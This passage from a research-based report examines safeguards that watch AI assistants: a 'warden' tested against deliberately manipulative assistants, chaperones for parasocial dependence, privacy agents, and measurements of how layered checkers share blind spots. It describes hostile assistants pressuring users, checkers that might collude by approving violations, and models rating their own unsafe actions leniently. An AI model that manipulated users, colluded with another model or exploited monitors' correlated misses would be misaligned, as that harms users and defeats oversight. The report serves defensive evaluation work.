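The warden also made people less likely to follow good advice. When the assistant was honest, the share of participants who made the right decision was 8.6 percentage points lower with a warden. Most of the drop was in hiring and investment. The warden mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates for steering, and it described honest advice to pick the fund with the best expected return as a possible push.

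In the other two scenarios, the effect was less clearly a drawback. Participants who refused an honest request for folder access usually offered something narrower, such as uploading only the files needed. In the board pitch, people with a warden chose the better plan more often.

Whether the warden is worth using depends on how often assistants are hostile. If a share h of conversations is hostile, the warden prevents 0.350 × h bad decisions and spoils 0.086 × (1 − h) good ones per conversation. If a bad decision and a spoiled good one are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when h is above about 20%. In the experiment, h was 50%. If only one conversation in 1,000 is hostile, a successful manipulation has to be more than about 245 times as bad as a rejected piece of good advice for the warden to do more good than harm. That could be true of a decision about someone's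 life savings, but not of one about where to have dinner. A warden that switches on only for decisions about money, account access and similar matters therefore makes more sense than one that comments on everything.

Showing fewer warnings might also help. In simulated conversations, the warden sent more than twice as many high-risk notes when the assistant was hostile as when it was honest. It sent medium-risk notes more often when the assistant was honest, so those notes were, if anything, evidence of an honest assistant. Nobody has tested a warden that sends only high-risk notes.

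### Weak wardens, strong wardens and a sceptical instruction

For these simulations, Wachowiak and colleagues had language models play the users as well. They ran 16,212 conversations across 14 scenarios, with models from seven families. In the main comparison, the strongest model of each family played the assistant and the weakest played the user.

| Warden | Hostile assistant's success |
|---|---|
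| None | 34.7% |
| As weak as the simulated user | 13.5% |
| Middle | 12.8% |
| As strong as the assistant | 10.8% |

The strong wardens did significantly better than the weak ones, but even a weak warden gave most of the protection. The final simulations cost roughly $700, or about four cents per conversation for all the models together, so a simple warden could be cheap enough to include in an ordinary subscription. Wrong warnings did more harm than in the human study, with wardens lowering the honest assistant's success by 14.8 points.

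Wachowiak and colleagues told some simulated users to watch for urgency, flattery and guilt, and to ask for evidence. This simple instruction was competitive with the wardens, although several wardens did better. Human participants did not receive the instruction, so the study can't show how much of the warden's benefit people could get from a short printed warning.

Explanations also seem to matter. The hostile assistant succeeded 23 points more often when the warden could send only a risk warning than when the warden could explain itself. But the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, and no single model predicted human choices well. The simulations are therefore useful for comparing wardens but much less useful for predicting how many people a warden would protect.

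### From the experiment to daily use

The participants were paid volunteers with an average age of about 30. They made hypothetical decisions in one sitting, after conversations of 9 to 11 messages. The study didn't test whether people would still read a warden's notes after a month. The testers in Anthropic's permission study became much less careful after 50 prompts, and people could become similarly careless about reading notes from a warden that comments often.

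The hostile assistant was also easier to counter because its instructions did not mention a warden. An assistant told about one could spread its pressure over several days, or tell the user in advance that such warning tools overreact. The warden may also have shared some of the assistant's blind spots, since the two came from related models.

The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the warden's advice from the effect of its presence, which may itself make people more suspicious. Participants who had a warden rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5. That trust would also help a warden whose supplier wanted to steer users, for example by privately talking them out of a good fund.

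### Chaperones and emotional dependence

Dependence on a chatbot develops over many exchanges, often without any single message that a policy would forbid. Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025) tested a checker for this in *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*. A parasocial relationship is a one-sided emotional bond, here a user's bond with a chatbot that can't return it.

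Rath and colleagues had Claude write 30 conversations of 20 messages each. In ten, the user formed a parasocial bond. In another ten, the chatbot flattered the user but no bond formed, and the last ten had neither. After every message, Claude read the conversation so far and answered five separate times whether it was parasocial. They then compared three rules for deciding from these answers when to block.

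| "Yes" votes needed | Parasocial conversations caught | Flattering conversations wrongly blocked | Ordinary conversations wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Three of five | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| One of five | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Requiring all five votes removed every false alarm and only slightly delayed the detection of parasocial conversations, from an average of 1.9 messages under the majority rule to 2.2. Rath and colleagues argue that a strict rule suits this harm because a missed message only postpones detection to the next one. The same argument wouldn't apply to a purchase or a leaked password, where a single miss can be enough to cause harm.

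The perfect score is weak evidence. The checker raised no false alarms on 20 harmless conversations and caught all ten parasocial ones, but with so few conversations, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%, and it could be missing about a quarter of parasocial conversations. The conversations were also unusually easy to classify. In one, a user is alone on a Friday night and the chatbot is "thrilled to have you all to myself". Claude had written such lines as examples of a parasocial chatbot and then recognised them. Real attachments may develop over months of pleasant conversation in which no line sounds alarming.

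Long relationships also make false alarms harder to avoid. Under the one-vote rule, the checker flagged only 5% of the messages in ordinary conversations, but this blocked three conversations out of ten. If its errors were unrelated, a checker that wrongly flagged one message in 1,000 would have about a 63% chance of interrupting a harmless relationship within 1,000 messages. The design also uses about ten times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot, though stopping at the first "no" vote would save some of those tokens.

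### Advice and paternalism

A chaperone is meant to block or replace a reply before the user sees it. Rath and colleagues showed sample replacements but did not test them on users. In the lonely Friday night example, the new reply says that evenings at home can be peaceful and asks what would make this one more enjoyable. That is probably better for the user. But a user who never learns of the change can't object to it or tell whether it was an improvement or manipulation. A private note leaves the original reply in place, so the user can see what the checker flagged and disagree.

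The argument for blocking is that people who depend on a chatbot may be the least likely to listen to a note about that dependence. More generally, what people want in the moment may differ from what they would choose after thinking it over. Someone who bets online may want better odds in the evening and want to quit the next morning. A checker that helps them find better odds helps them lose money, but one that tries to stop them from betting overrules an adult who hasn't asked for that.

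The user can settle some of these conflicts in advance, for example by telling the checker to block betting advice and to wait three days before accepting a change to this rule. The checker then blocks on the user's authority rather than its supplier's idea of a good life. This doesn't work for every commitment, because people change their minds for good reasons. Someone who asked for help staying in a marriage a year ago may now need help leaving it. Standing instructions should therefore expire unless the user renews them. Without a current instruction, the checker should only advise, not block. For children, a parent may reasonably set the rules.

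### Guardian angels

A much more ambitious proposal is to train a model to imitate the user. In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern Branwen (2026), an independent writer on AI, describes a model that learns one person's values, preferences and personality, then acts for that person and screens what reaches them. Branwen's great-aunt stopped trusting herself to handle phone scams, and her daughter now screens her calls. Branwen asks why younger people should expect to do better once AI is writing the scams.

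The model would first train on the user's emails, chats and notes. It would then update its weights on each new text or correction as it arrived, a method called dynamic evaluation. Several copies of the model would predict what the user wants, and when they disagreed, the model would ask the user and learn from the answer. Branwen expects that the model would eventually ask only a few hard questions a day.

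Branwen also expects such a model to resist planted instructions. An ordinary assistant serves anybody, so almost any instruction could have come from a legitimate user. A model of one person could treat a request to email that person's passwords to a stranger as the person would treat a phishing email, because the person would have no reason to send them. This is still speculative, and people do fall for phishing emails. In summer 2026 Branwen was exploring a first prototype trained on Branwen's own writing, but *Guardian Angels* gives no results from it.

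Branwen strongly opposes paternalism. Under the principle of "mental sovereignty", the model may not guide the user in any direction that does not come from the user, which rules out a developer's own safety rules or ideas about social harmony. Branwen also wants the model to help users develop their ideals and become themselves. These aims conflict for the person who bets. Emails and bank records show what people did, which can differ from what they wish they had done, and a model that learns from such records may become very good at predicting the next bet.

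A checker that imitates its user would also imitate the user's weaknesses, so a person who is easily flattered would get a guardian angel that flattery can sway. A warden is useful partly because its decisions don't depend on what the user wants at that moment. Because a guardian angel would follow its user's values even when they are bad, other people would still need a checker that the user doesn't control to protect them.

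The price would exclude most people at first. Branwen advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month in mid-2026. Branwen estimates that constant retraining costs over three times as much as ordinary use, or over six times as much with three copies. Branwen expects prices to fall and has founded a company to develop the idea. The company would start with customers such as executives and researchers.

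The model would also contain nearly everything about its user. A thief who copied it would get the user's secrets and could use the copy to impersonate the user to friends. Branwen considers home computers too unreliable and too easy to steal, and ordinary cloud services no better, because US law gives people little privacy in records that another company holds. Branwen instead proposes a dedicated, tamper-proof server that uses encrypted connections and that the user can check before trusting.

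### Agents with a duty of loyalty

An agent can be loyal without being a copy. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes agents that serve a platform company from "agent advocates", which represent only the user. A platform between buyers and sellers can profit by shaping what each side sees. It would have less room to do this if both sides had their own advocates. An advocate could read a social media feed for its user and pass on the posts without the advertising, or watch a marketplace for signs of unfair treatment.

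They expect platform agents to dominate by default, because the platforms already have the users, the data and large investments to recover. They also accept that a company selling advocates has the same profit motive and may later act against its users. Their main remedy is public access to capable open models and affordable computing power, so that no platform can withdraw the model an advocate runs on. This solves only part of the problem, because a company can run an honest open model and still take a commission from the shops that its software searches first.

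Legal scholars want to deal with commissions through a duty of loyalty, like the one a lawyer owes a client. In *Rise of the Knowmebots*, Whitt (2025) warns that without such duties, personal agents may become "double agents" that claim to represent the user while secretly working for others. Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on the companies that develop and deploy an agent, because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. The companies would have to disclose commercial ties, avoid steering users towards their own products against the users' interests, and use the data only for the task unless the user agrees to more. They would also need consent before certain high-stakes actions.

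Disclosure alone would not be enough, since the user never sees the options the agent passed over. Lawsuits have a similar weakness, because a customer who overpays by $25 probably won't notice and has little reason to sue. A user-side checker could repeat a sample of the agent's searches and compare the prices, which might reveal a pattern of overpayment across many small purchases.

For now, the duty is mostly a proposal. Greenwood (2026) observes in *Loyal Agent Evals* that AI companies generally don't accept such a role in their consumer terms. Greenwood's work is part of a project trying to make loyalty measurable. The project will test agents in isolated environments, with a language model as the judge, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*. The nonprofit Consumer Reports is a partner, and its *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and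 Microsoft among a workshop's participants. A judge that reads only the agent's explanation could miss the $425 offer, so the tests need to include the options the agent didn't choose.

### Whether the provider lets the checker in

The researchers who tested the warden controlled the whole conversation, so the warden could read everything. An outside warden, like other middleware, would generally need the provider's cooperation to work inside a popular assistant's app.

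A US court case has removed one legal threat to outside agents, at least for now. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose agent shopped on Amazon's site for users, and in March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of password-protected accounts. The order never took effect, and on August 4 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated it. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Ballard Spahr (2026), another law firm, adds that the court ruled this way partly because the information on the screen passed through the user's own device.

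That detail favours a warden that runs on the user's computer and reads what the user can already see. A service that collected the conversation on its own servers might fare worse. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two computer-access laws, and it did not order any website to allow an agent. A provider could still block one by technical means.

The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on July 21, 2026, would go further. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the bill is pending in committee. The June draft (*AI AGENT Act of 2026*) would let users appoint an outside agent on any online service with more than 50 million US customers. The definition includes AI services, so it could cover the largest chatbots. But the draft describes agents that manage a user's interactions and purchases, and it doesn't specify whether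 an agent that only reads along and warns the user would qualify.

Providers would have to offer access on fair terms, but they could charge reasonable fees for heavy use, set security standards and refuse agents that failed them. An agent's supplier could appeal a refusal to the Federal Trade Commission. The supplier could charge users but could not use their data for advertising, even with their consent. Davis Wright Tremaine expects such duties to push suppliers towards subscriptions, flat fees or business sponsors. A sponsor would need watching, because the supplier would have reason to please it too.

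Warner's draft also contains the conflict between a user's present wishes and considered interests. It forbids an agent to act against the user's directions or to cause the user foreseeable harm, but it doesn't specify which rule takes priority when the user directs something harmful. A warden can warn the user and then let the user decide, but an agent that places the bets itself has to choose which rule to follow.

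### Privacy agents

Any checker that protects the user by reading their messages also learns about them. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent that would answer websites' requests for consent, such as cookie banners, according to the user's attitude to privacy. It would handle routine cases itself, ask the user about unclear or risky ones, and suggest another site if even the minimum consent seemed too dangerous. Because a record of what someone browses and prefers to hide is itself sensitive, Freiberger would store it on the user's device and keep general patterns instead of a detailed history. The agent is untested, and Freiberger leaves open who is responsible if it misreads a policy.

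In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) build and test GAAP, a system that controls what an assistant sends to outside services. GAAP tracks each private item, such as a passport number, and applies fixed rules about who may receive it, whereas many privacy filters ask a language model whether a message looks safe. GAAP runs alongside the user's agent, normally on the user's machine.

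Suppose the user asks the agent to check in for a flight. The agent looks up the passport number in GAAP's private store and tries to send it to the airline. If the user has never approved this, GAAP stops and prompts the user for permission. It saves the answer, so it won't prompt again for the same item and recipient. Later the user asks the agent to email the check-in confirmation to a friend. GAAP has logged that the airline received the passport number, so it assumes the confirmation may contain the number and prompts the user about the friend too. A filter that checked each message separately could easily miss this connection.

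GAAP blocked every data disclosure attack in the tests, including some that beat other advanced systems, and lowered the task completion rate by at most 10%. The protection works even if the assistant is dishonest or fails to recognise an attack, but it requires correct descriptions of what each outside service does with data. Stanley and colleagues hope volunteers will write and review these descriptions in public. Users also have to keep private details out of their requests, for instance by writing "my age" and letting the agent look up the number.

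The system protects only confidentiality. It would not stop an agent from buying the $450 item if the user had agreed to share a card number with that shop. It also relies on the user's answers, so someone who says yes to every question will gradually let the assistant send everything. Saving each answer reduces the number of questions, but a careless approval then stays in force until the user changes it.

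## Testing whether checker and assistant fail together

Suppose an assistant's own safeguards miss 10% of harmful requests and its checker misses 17%, the rate Anthropic measured for Claude Code's auto mode. If the two make their mistakes independently, both miss only 1.7% of harmful requests (10% × 17%). This reduction is the main reason to use several safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of five safeguards that each fail once in 100 cases. If they fail independently, all five would fail in the same case only once in ten billion cases.

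Multiplication gives too low a figure when two safeguards tend to miss the same requests. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates, and let r be the correlation between the two sets of misses, which is 0 if they are independent. The share of harmful requests that both miss is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), this formula is exact as long as both safeguards judge the same inputs. In the example, r = 0.5 gives 0.017 + 0.5 × 0.113 = 0.073, or 7.3%, more than four times the figure for independent errors.

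| Correlation r | Requests that both miss | Assistant's misses that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 4.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 27% |
| 0.74 (the maximum here) | 10% | 0% |

The last column shows how much protection the checker adds. A checker that catches 83% of harmful requests in a test may catch far fewer of the ones that get past the assistant.

The correlation cannot reach 1 in this example, because the safeguards can both miss at most the 10% that the assistant misses. When p₁ is the smaller rate, the highest possible r is √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁))), which is 0.74 here. An r of 0.5 is therefore two thirds of the way to complete overlap. This maximum depends on the miss rates, so operators comparing several checkers should look at the joint miss rate as well as r.

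### Why separate systems miss the same things

Two systems can fail together without any link between them. Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plain and 10% are disguised. The assistant misses 4% of the plain requests and 64% of the disguised ones, while the checker misses 10% and 80%. Their overall miss rates are still 10% and 17%. Their errors are unrelated within each group, but both miss the same 5.5% of all harmful requests, because most disguised requests get past both.

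*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different checkers missed the same actions, using 560 actions that a checker should block, such as deleting a production database. Several language models judged each action, and so did a rule layer, a program that compares the action's text with 174 fixed patterns. Two of the language models missed 10.5% of the actions each. If their errors were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.43. The rule layer missed more on its own, 13.4%, but it and one of those language models both missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected from independent errors.

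Yang also expresses overlap as a number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the assistant and checker above, g is 13%, and a joint miss rate of 7.3% gives n = 1.28. The two safeguards do the work of about one and a quarter independent ones. When Yang counted referrals to a human as misses, pairs of language models came out at 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and a language model paired with the rule layer came out at 1.86 to 2.09.

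A checker's accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but groups of three language models were already catching all the additional actions it caught.

The rule layer's independence has limits. It missed 52.9% of a set of actions from areas its rules did not target. On another set, where the rule layer and the language models all missed most cases, its errors overlapped more with theirs. The test also included no attacker trying to get past the rules, and someone who knows a list of patterns can write an action that matches none of them.

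Yang could not settle how much of the overlap between language models comes from difficult items, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62% depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. In a test of seven safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed attributed 71% of the association to difficulty, excluding pairs with the guard model. Operators need to know this share because replacing a checker with an unrelated model doesn't help with requests that are hard for any model. Those requests require a checker that works differently or has more information.

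### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Simple agreement is a misleading measure of overlap, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) that corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

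To find the observed agreement on a question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each possible answer and add up the products. Then average over all questions. The expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their errors were unrelated. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and each question has k options, it is

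a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and 1 means that they always agree.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each and are completely sure of every answer. Each gets 80 right, and they both get 70 of the same questions right. They are both wrong on ten questions and choose the same wrong answer on eight of those, so their observed agreement is 78%. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 65.3%, so CAPA is (78 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3) = 0.37.

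When the only possible verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", two wrong verdicts on the same request always match. In the earlier example with r = 0.5, the assistant and checker agree on 87.7% of harmful requests. Independent systems would agree on 76.4%, so CAPA is 0.48.

CAPA's use of probabilities is an advantage for checkers with a threshold. If one model gives a request a 49% chance of being harmful and another gives it 51%, a 50% threshold puts them on opposite sides. CAPA still counts the two models as almost identical, and a slightly different request might get past both.

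Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, object that CAPA counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, although a backup matters only when something fails. The mix of test items can also affect the score, because Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, found that models' errors can be correlated to different degrees on good and bad cases. An operator worried about misses should therefore calculate CAPA on harmful items alone and report the joint miss rate beside it.

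### Judges that favour similar models

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language models grade similar models more generously. Nine models graded other models' written answers to exam questions without seeing the answer key. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family, graded a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

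The correlation between a model's similarity to a judge and the marks that judge gave it averaged 0.84 across the judges. This is partly because better models resemble the judges more and also deserve higher marks. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

If a model similar to the assistant labels the test items, it may label a harmful reply as acceptable for the same reason that the assistant wrote it. The reply is then not counted as a miss, and the test understates how often the assistant and checker fail together. People should label at least the items on which the assistant, the checker and the labelling model all agree, since a mistake shared by all three would be among those.

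### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, while random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of the excess probably comes from wrong answers that would tempt any reader.

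Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A difference in vendor is therefore weak evidence that the checker and the assistant will make different mistakes.

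Studies from 2026 find the same pattern in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. On a general benchmark, the models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On a safety dataset, the correlation was 0.60.

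On the general benchmark, errors by leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the small models made many more mistakes and were right on only about two thirds of the pairs. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time on this benchmark, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven. On the safety dataset, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

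Correlated errors also limit what an operator gains by adding more models. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving five small models two prompts each, and measured a ρ of 0.206. By the formula, those ten judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

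Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact checking and code review. One model made nearly the same errors each time it was run, so a majority vote of three runs was hardly better than a single run. For open-weight models from different families, the correlation between their underlying tendencies to err was about 0.6. The joint-miss formula instead uses r, the correlation between the errors themselves. For miss rates of 10% and 17%, r is about 0.33, which gives a joint miss rate of 5.4%.

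A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong option. Models' forecasting errors also overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

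Most of these tests used exam questions, forecasts or choices between two responses. Their results are a good reason not to assume by default that a checker and an assistant fail independently, but they can't be used to determine r for a particular assistant and checker.

### How much lineage matters

A checker and an assistant are most closely related when they share a pretraining run, the long first stage of training in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training and recorded how often each failed to refuse each of about 3,200 harmful prompts. The failure rates of two models from the same pretraining run had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for models from runs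 on different data.

A guard model fine-tuned from the assistant's own base model shares the assistant's pretraining run, as gpt-oss-safeguard does when it checks gpt-oss. Fine-tuning a model to classify text changes it more than the safety training in this experiment did, so the guard's overlap with the assistant may be well below 0.984. The result still gives an operator a reason to measure the overlap before relying on such a pair. Even the least related models in the experiment had similar weaknesses, so using a checker from a different lineage doesn't remove the overlap.

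Coming from the same company seems to matter less. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies. One company's models may come from different pretraining runs, and rival companies may train on much of the same text. Li and Hai also found no clear effect of model family on shared misses after adjusting for capability and task. Lineage is only one influence on how much a checker helps. The warden in the manipulation study helped even though it came from the same family as the assistant.

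### Traits that pass through training data

A checker can also pick up traits from the assistant if it trains on text the assistant wrote. One surprising form of this is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A language model instructed to love cats, the "teacher", continues lists of random numbers. Researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a second copy of the model, the "student", on the rest. The student never sees the instruction or any mention of cats, yet it becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

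The effect is much stronger when teacher and student share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counting the students that showed the preference more strongly than any comparison student. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students passed this test, and their probability of naming the animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When their starting weights and the order of their training data differed, 19% passed, with a median rise of 0.8 points. The effect can therefore occur without a shared base, but it is usually tiny.

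Skills can pass between models too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model became better at counting letters after training on a more skilled copy's answers to unrelated questions. A student built on a different base model gained nothing; it scored 9.5%, and its comparison model scored 9.3%. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of animal preferences between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

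Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and it usually faded when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. But Tang and colleagues found transfer after training all the weights of one small model.

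Guard developers often use language models to write or filter training examples, as Anthropic does for its Constitutional Classifiers. If the guard and the model that writes its examples are built on the same base model, the guard may pick up some of that model's traits even after the examples are checked for bad content. These experiments measured preferences and skills rather than what a guard fails to catch, so they don't show that any guard has inherited a blind spot this way. But they give operators good reason to ask vendors which model wrote the training examples, as well as which base model the guard uses.

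### Testing a claim about lineage

Statistical tests can sometimes check a vendor's claim that its guard is unrelated to the assistant. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests for whether two models started from separate sets of random weights.

The main test of whether two models started separately relies on the arbitrary order of a model's internal units. Shuffling the units along with their connections doesn't change what the model does. Models that started separately should have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned copy keeps most units where the original had them. The test matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether matched units share the same position more often than expected by chance.

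Zhu and colleagues tried this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. The test correctly identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs in which one model had received extensive further training. They also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, came from Meta's Llama 2. Someone could hide a copy from this test by shuffling its units, so Zhu and colleagues developed a second test that first lines up the two models' units. The second test also works when the architectures differ.

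Both tests require the models' weights, which a company that rents its assistant doesn't have. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers tests that don't need the other model's weights, but the tester needs its own model's training data. So the assistant's developer could run such a test on a vendor's guard, but most deployers could not.

A test of this kind can expose a vendor whose checker is a relabelled copy of the assistant's model, but passing it doesn't show that the two models make different mistakes. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if their starting weights were independent, even if both trained on the same data or one trained on the other's outputs.

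### Leniency towards a model's own work

Some products ask an assistant to check its own actions, which saves money because the model has already processed the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that where an action appears in the conversation affects how a model judges it. They tested ten models, changing only whether the action appeared in a user's message in a new conversation or in the model's own output, either earlier in the same reply or in a previous turn.

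Khullar and colleagues had models write fixes for software bugs and then rate how likely each fix was to be correct. They compared the ratings with the results of automatic tests. Their measure was AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A perfect rater scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Where the fix appeared | AUROC |
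|---|---|
| In a user's message, in a fresh context | 0.99 |
| In the model's own previous turn | 0.92 |
| In the same reply as the rating | 0.89 |

The ratings became less accurate mainly because the models gave broken fixes higher marks. In another experiment, a model was five times as likely to approve insecure code that it had written after following planted instructions. In some extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action.

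Telling the model who had written the code made little difference. Average ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Letting the model reason more didn't reliably help. This effect differs from self-preference, in which a model rates its own outputs above other models', because here the judge rates the same action every time.

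The remedy is to start a fresh context and present the action as material from outside. A checker that runs as a separate call usually does this already, but a follow-up question such as "was that safe?" stays in the same context. The experiments were fairly simple, so it is uncertain how large the effect is in long sessions.

Ordinary tests can miss this leniency because they usually give the checker a fixed set of examples that another model or a person wrote. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated fixes that GPT-5 had written, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the fixes appeared as Sonnet's own earlier turns. To detect the leniency, an operator has to test the model on actions it has just taken.

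Running the checker in a fresh context removes this leniency, but if the checker and assistant are the same model, both may still fail to recognise the same danger. Deliberate collusion, in which the checker recognises a violation but approves it to benefit the assistant, could also produce joint misses, so joint misses alone are not evidence of intent.

### A test procedure

The quickest way to measure overlap is to run the checker on the assistant's failures. The operator collects requests that people have labelled harmful, runs the assistant on them with the checker off, and keeps the ones the assistant answered. In the example at the start, an independent checker would miss about 17% of these, and a checker with r = 0.5 would miss about 73%. With 50 such requests, the expected misses would be roughly 9 and 37, so even a small test can reveal a serious overlap.

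A checker that reads only replies needs a different comparison, because a refusal contains nothing harmful for it to flag. The operator can show it harmful replies from the assistant and equally harmful replies that an unrelated model gave to the same requests. If the checker misses more of the assistant's replies, the two probably fail to recognize the same kinds of harm.

The operator must also decide whether referring an item to a human counts as a catch. This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the model that referred the most items. A referral should count only if somebody will review it before the harm occurs. Recording a version number with each verdict is useful here too. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5 and received an older version in 50 of 112 batches.

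Next, the operator runs several candidate checkers of different lineages on the same items, including one from a different pretraining run and, where the task allows, a set of fixed rules. The candidates should all have the same false positive rate, since a checker that flags everything would have no joint misses. The best addition is the candidate with the fewest joint misses, even if another is more accurate alone.

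Tieman and Markou's method can shorten a long list of candidates using only the models' ordinary answers to open-ended prompts. It uses a compression program to measure how many patterns two models' texts share, correcting for how often each character appears. Among 38 models, the least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship was fairly weak for individual pairs, so the method can help choose candidates but can't replace the test of joint misses.

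The chosen combination then needs to be tested as a whole, because safeguards can affect one another. One may change a request before the next one reads it, and an attacker can adapt to all of them at once. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, the system refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with the 60% predicted from each safeguard's separate results. The combination was also less resistant to attack than those separate results suggested.

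Finally, the operator should vary the evidence that each checker reads. If an assistant is about to refund a customer whose email falsely claims that a parcel never arrived, two unrelated models that read only the email may both approve the refund, but a checker with access to the courier's records can see that the customer signed for the parcel. The operator can test for such shared errors by placing a false statement in one source at a time and recording which checkers accept it. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports that, in tests on payments, requiring approval from checkers that read at least two different sources was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%.

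## Proving that the declared checker was run

A checker that does well in tests doesn't protect users if the deployer later disables it. Switching it off saves the deployer money and avoids complaints about blocked replies, and users see the same chat window either way. The project page for *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* illustrates the problem with a fictional investment assistant. The company behind it advertises fact-checked, unbiased answers, but has turned off the fact checker and told the assistant to exaggerate the prospects of the company's own shares. If a user asks whether to buy them, the assistant enthusiastically says yes, and the user cannot tell that the answer wasn't checked.

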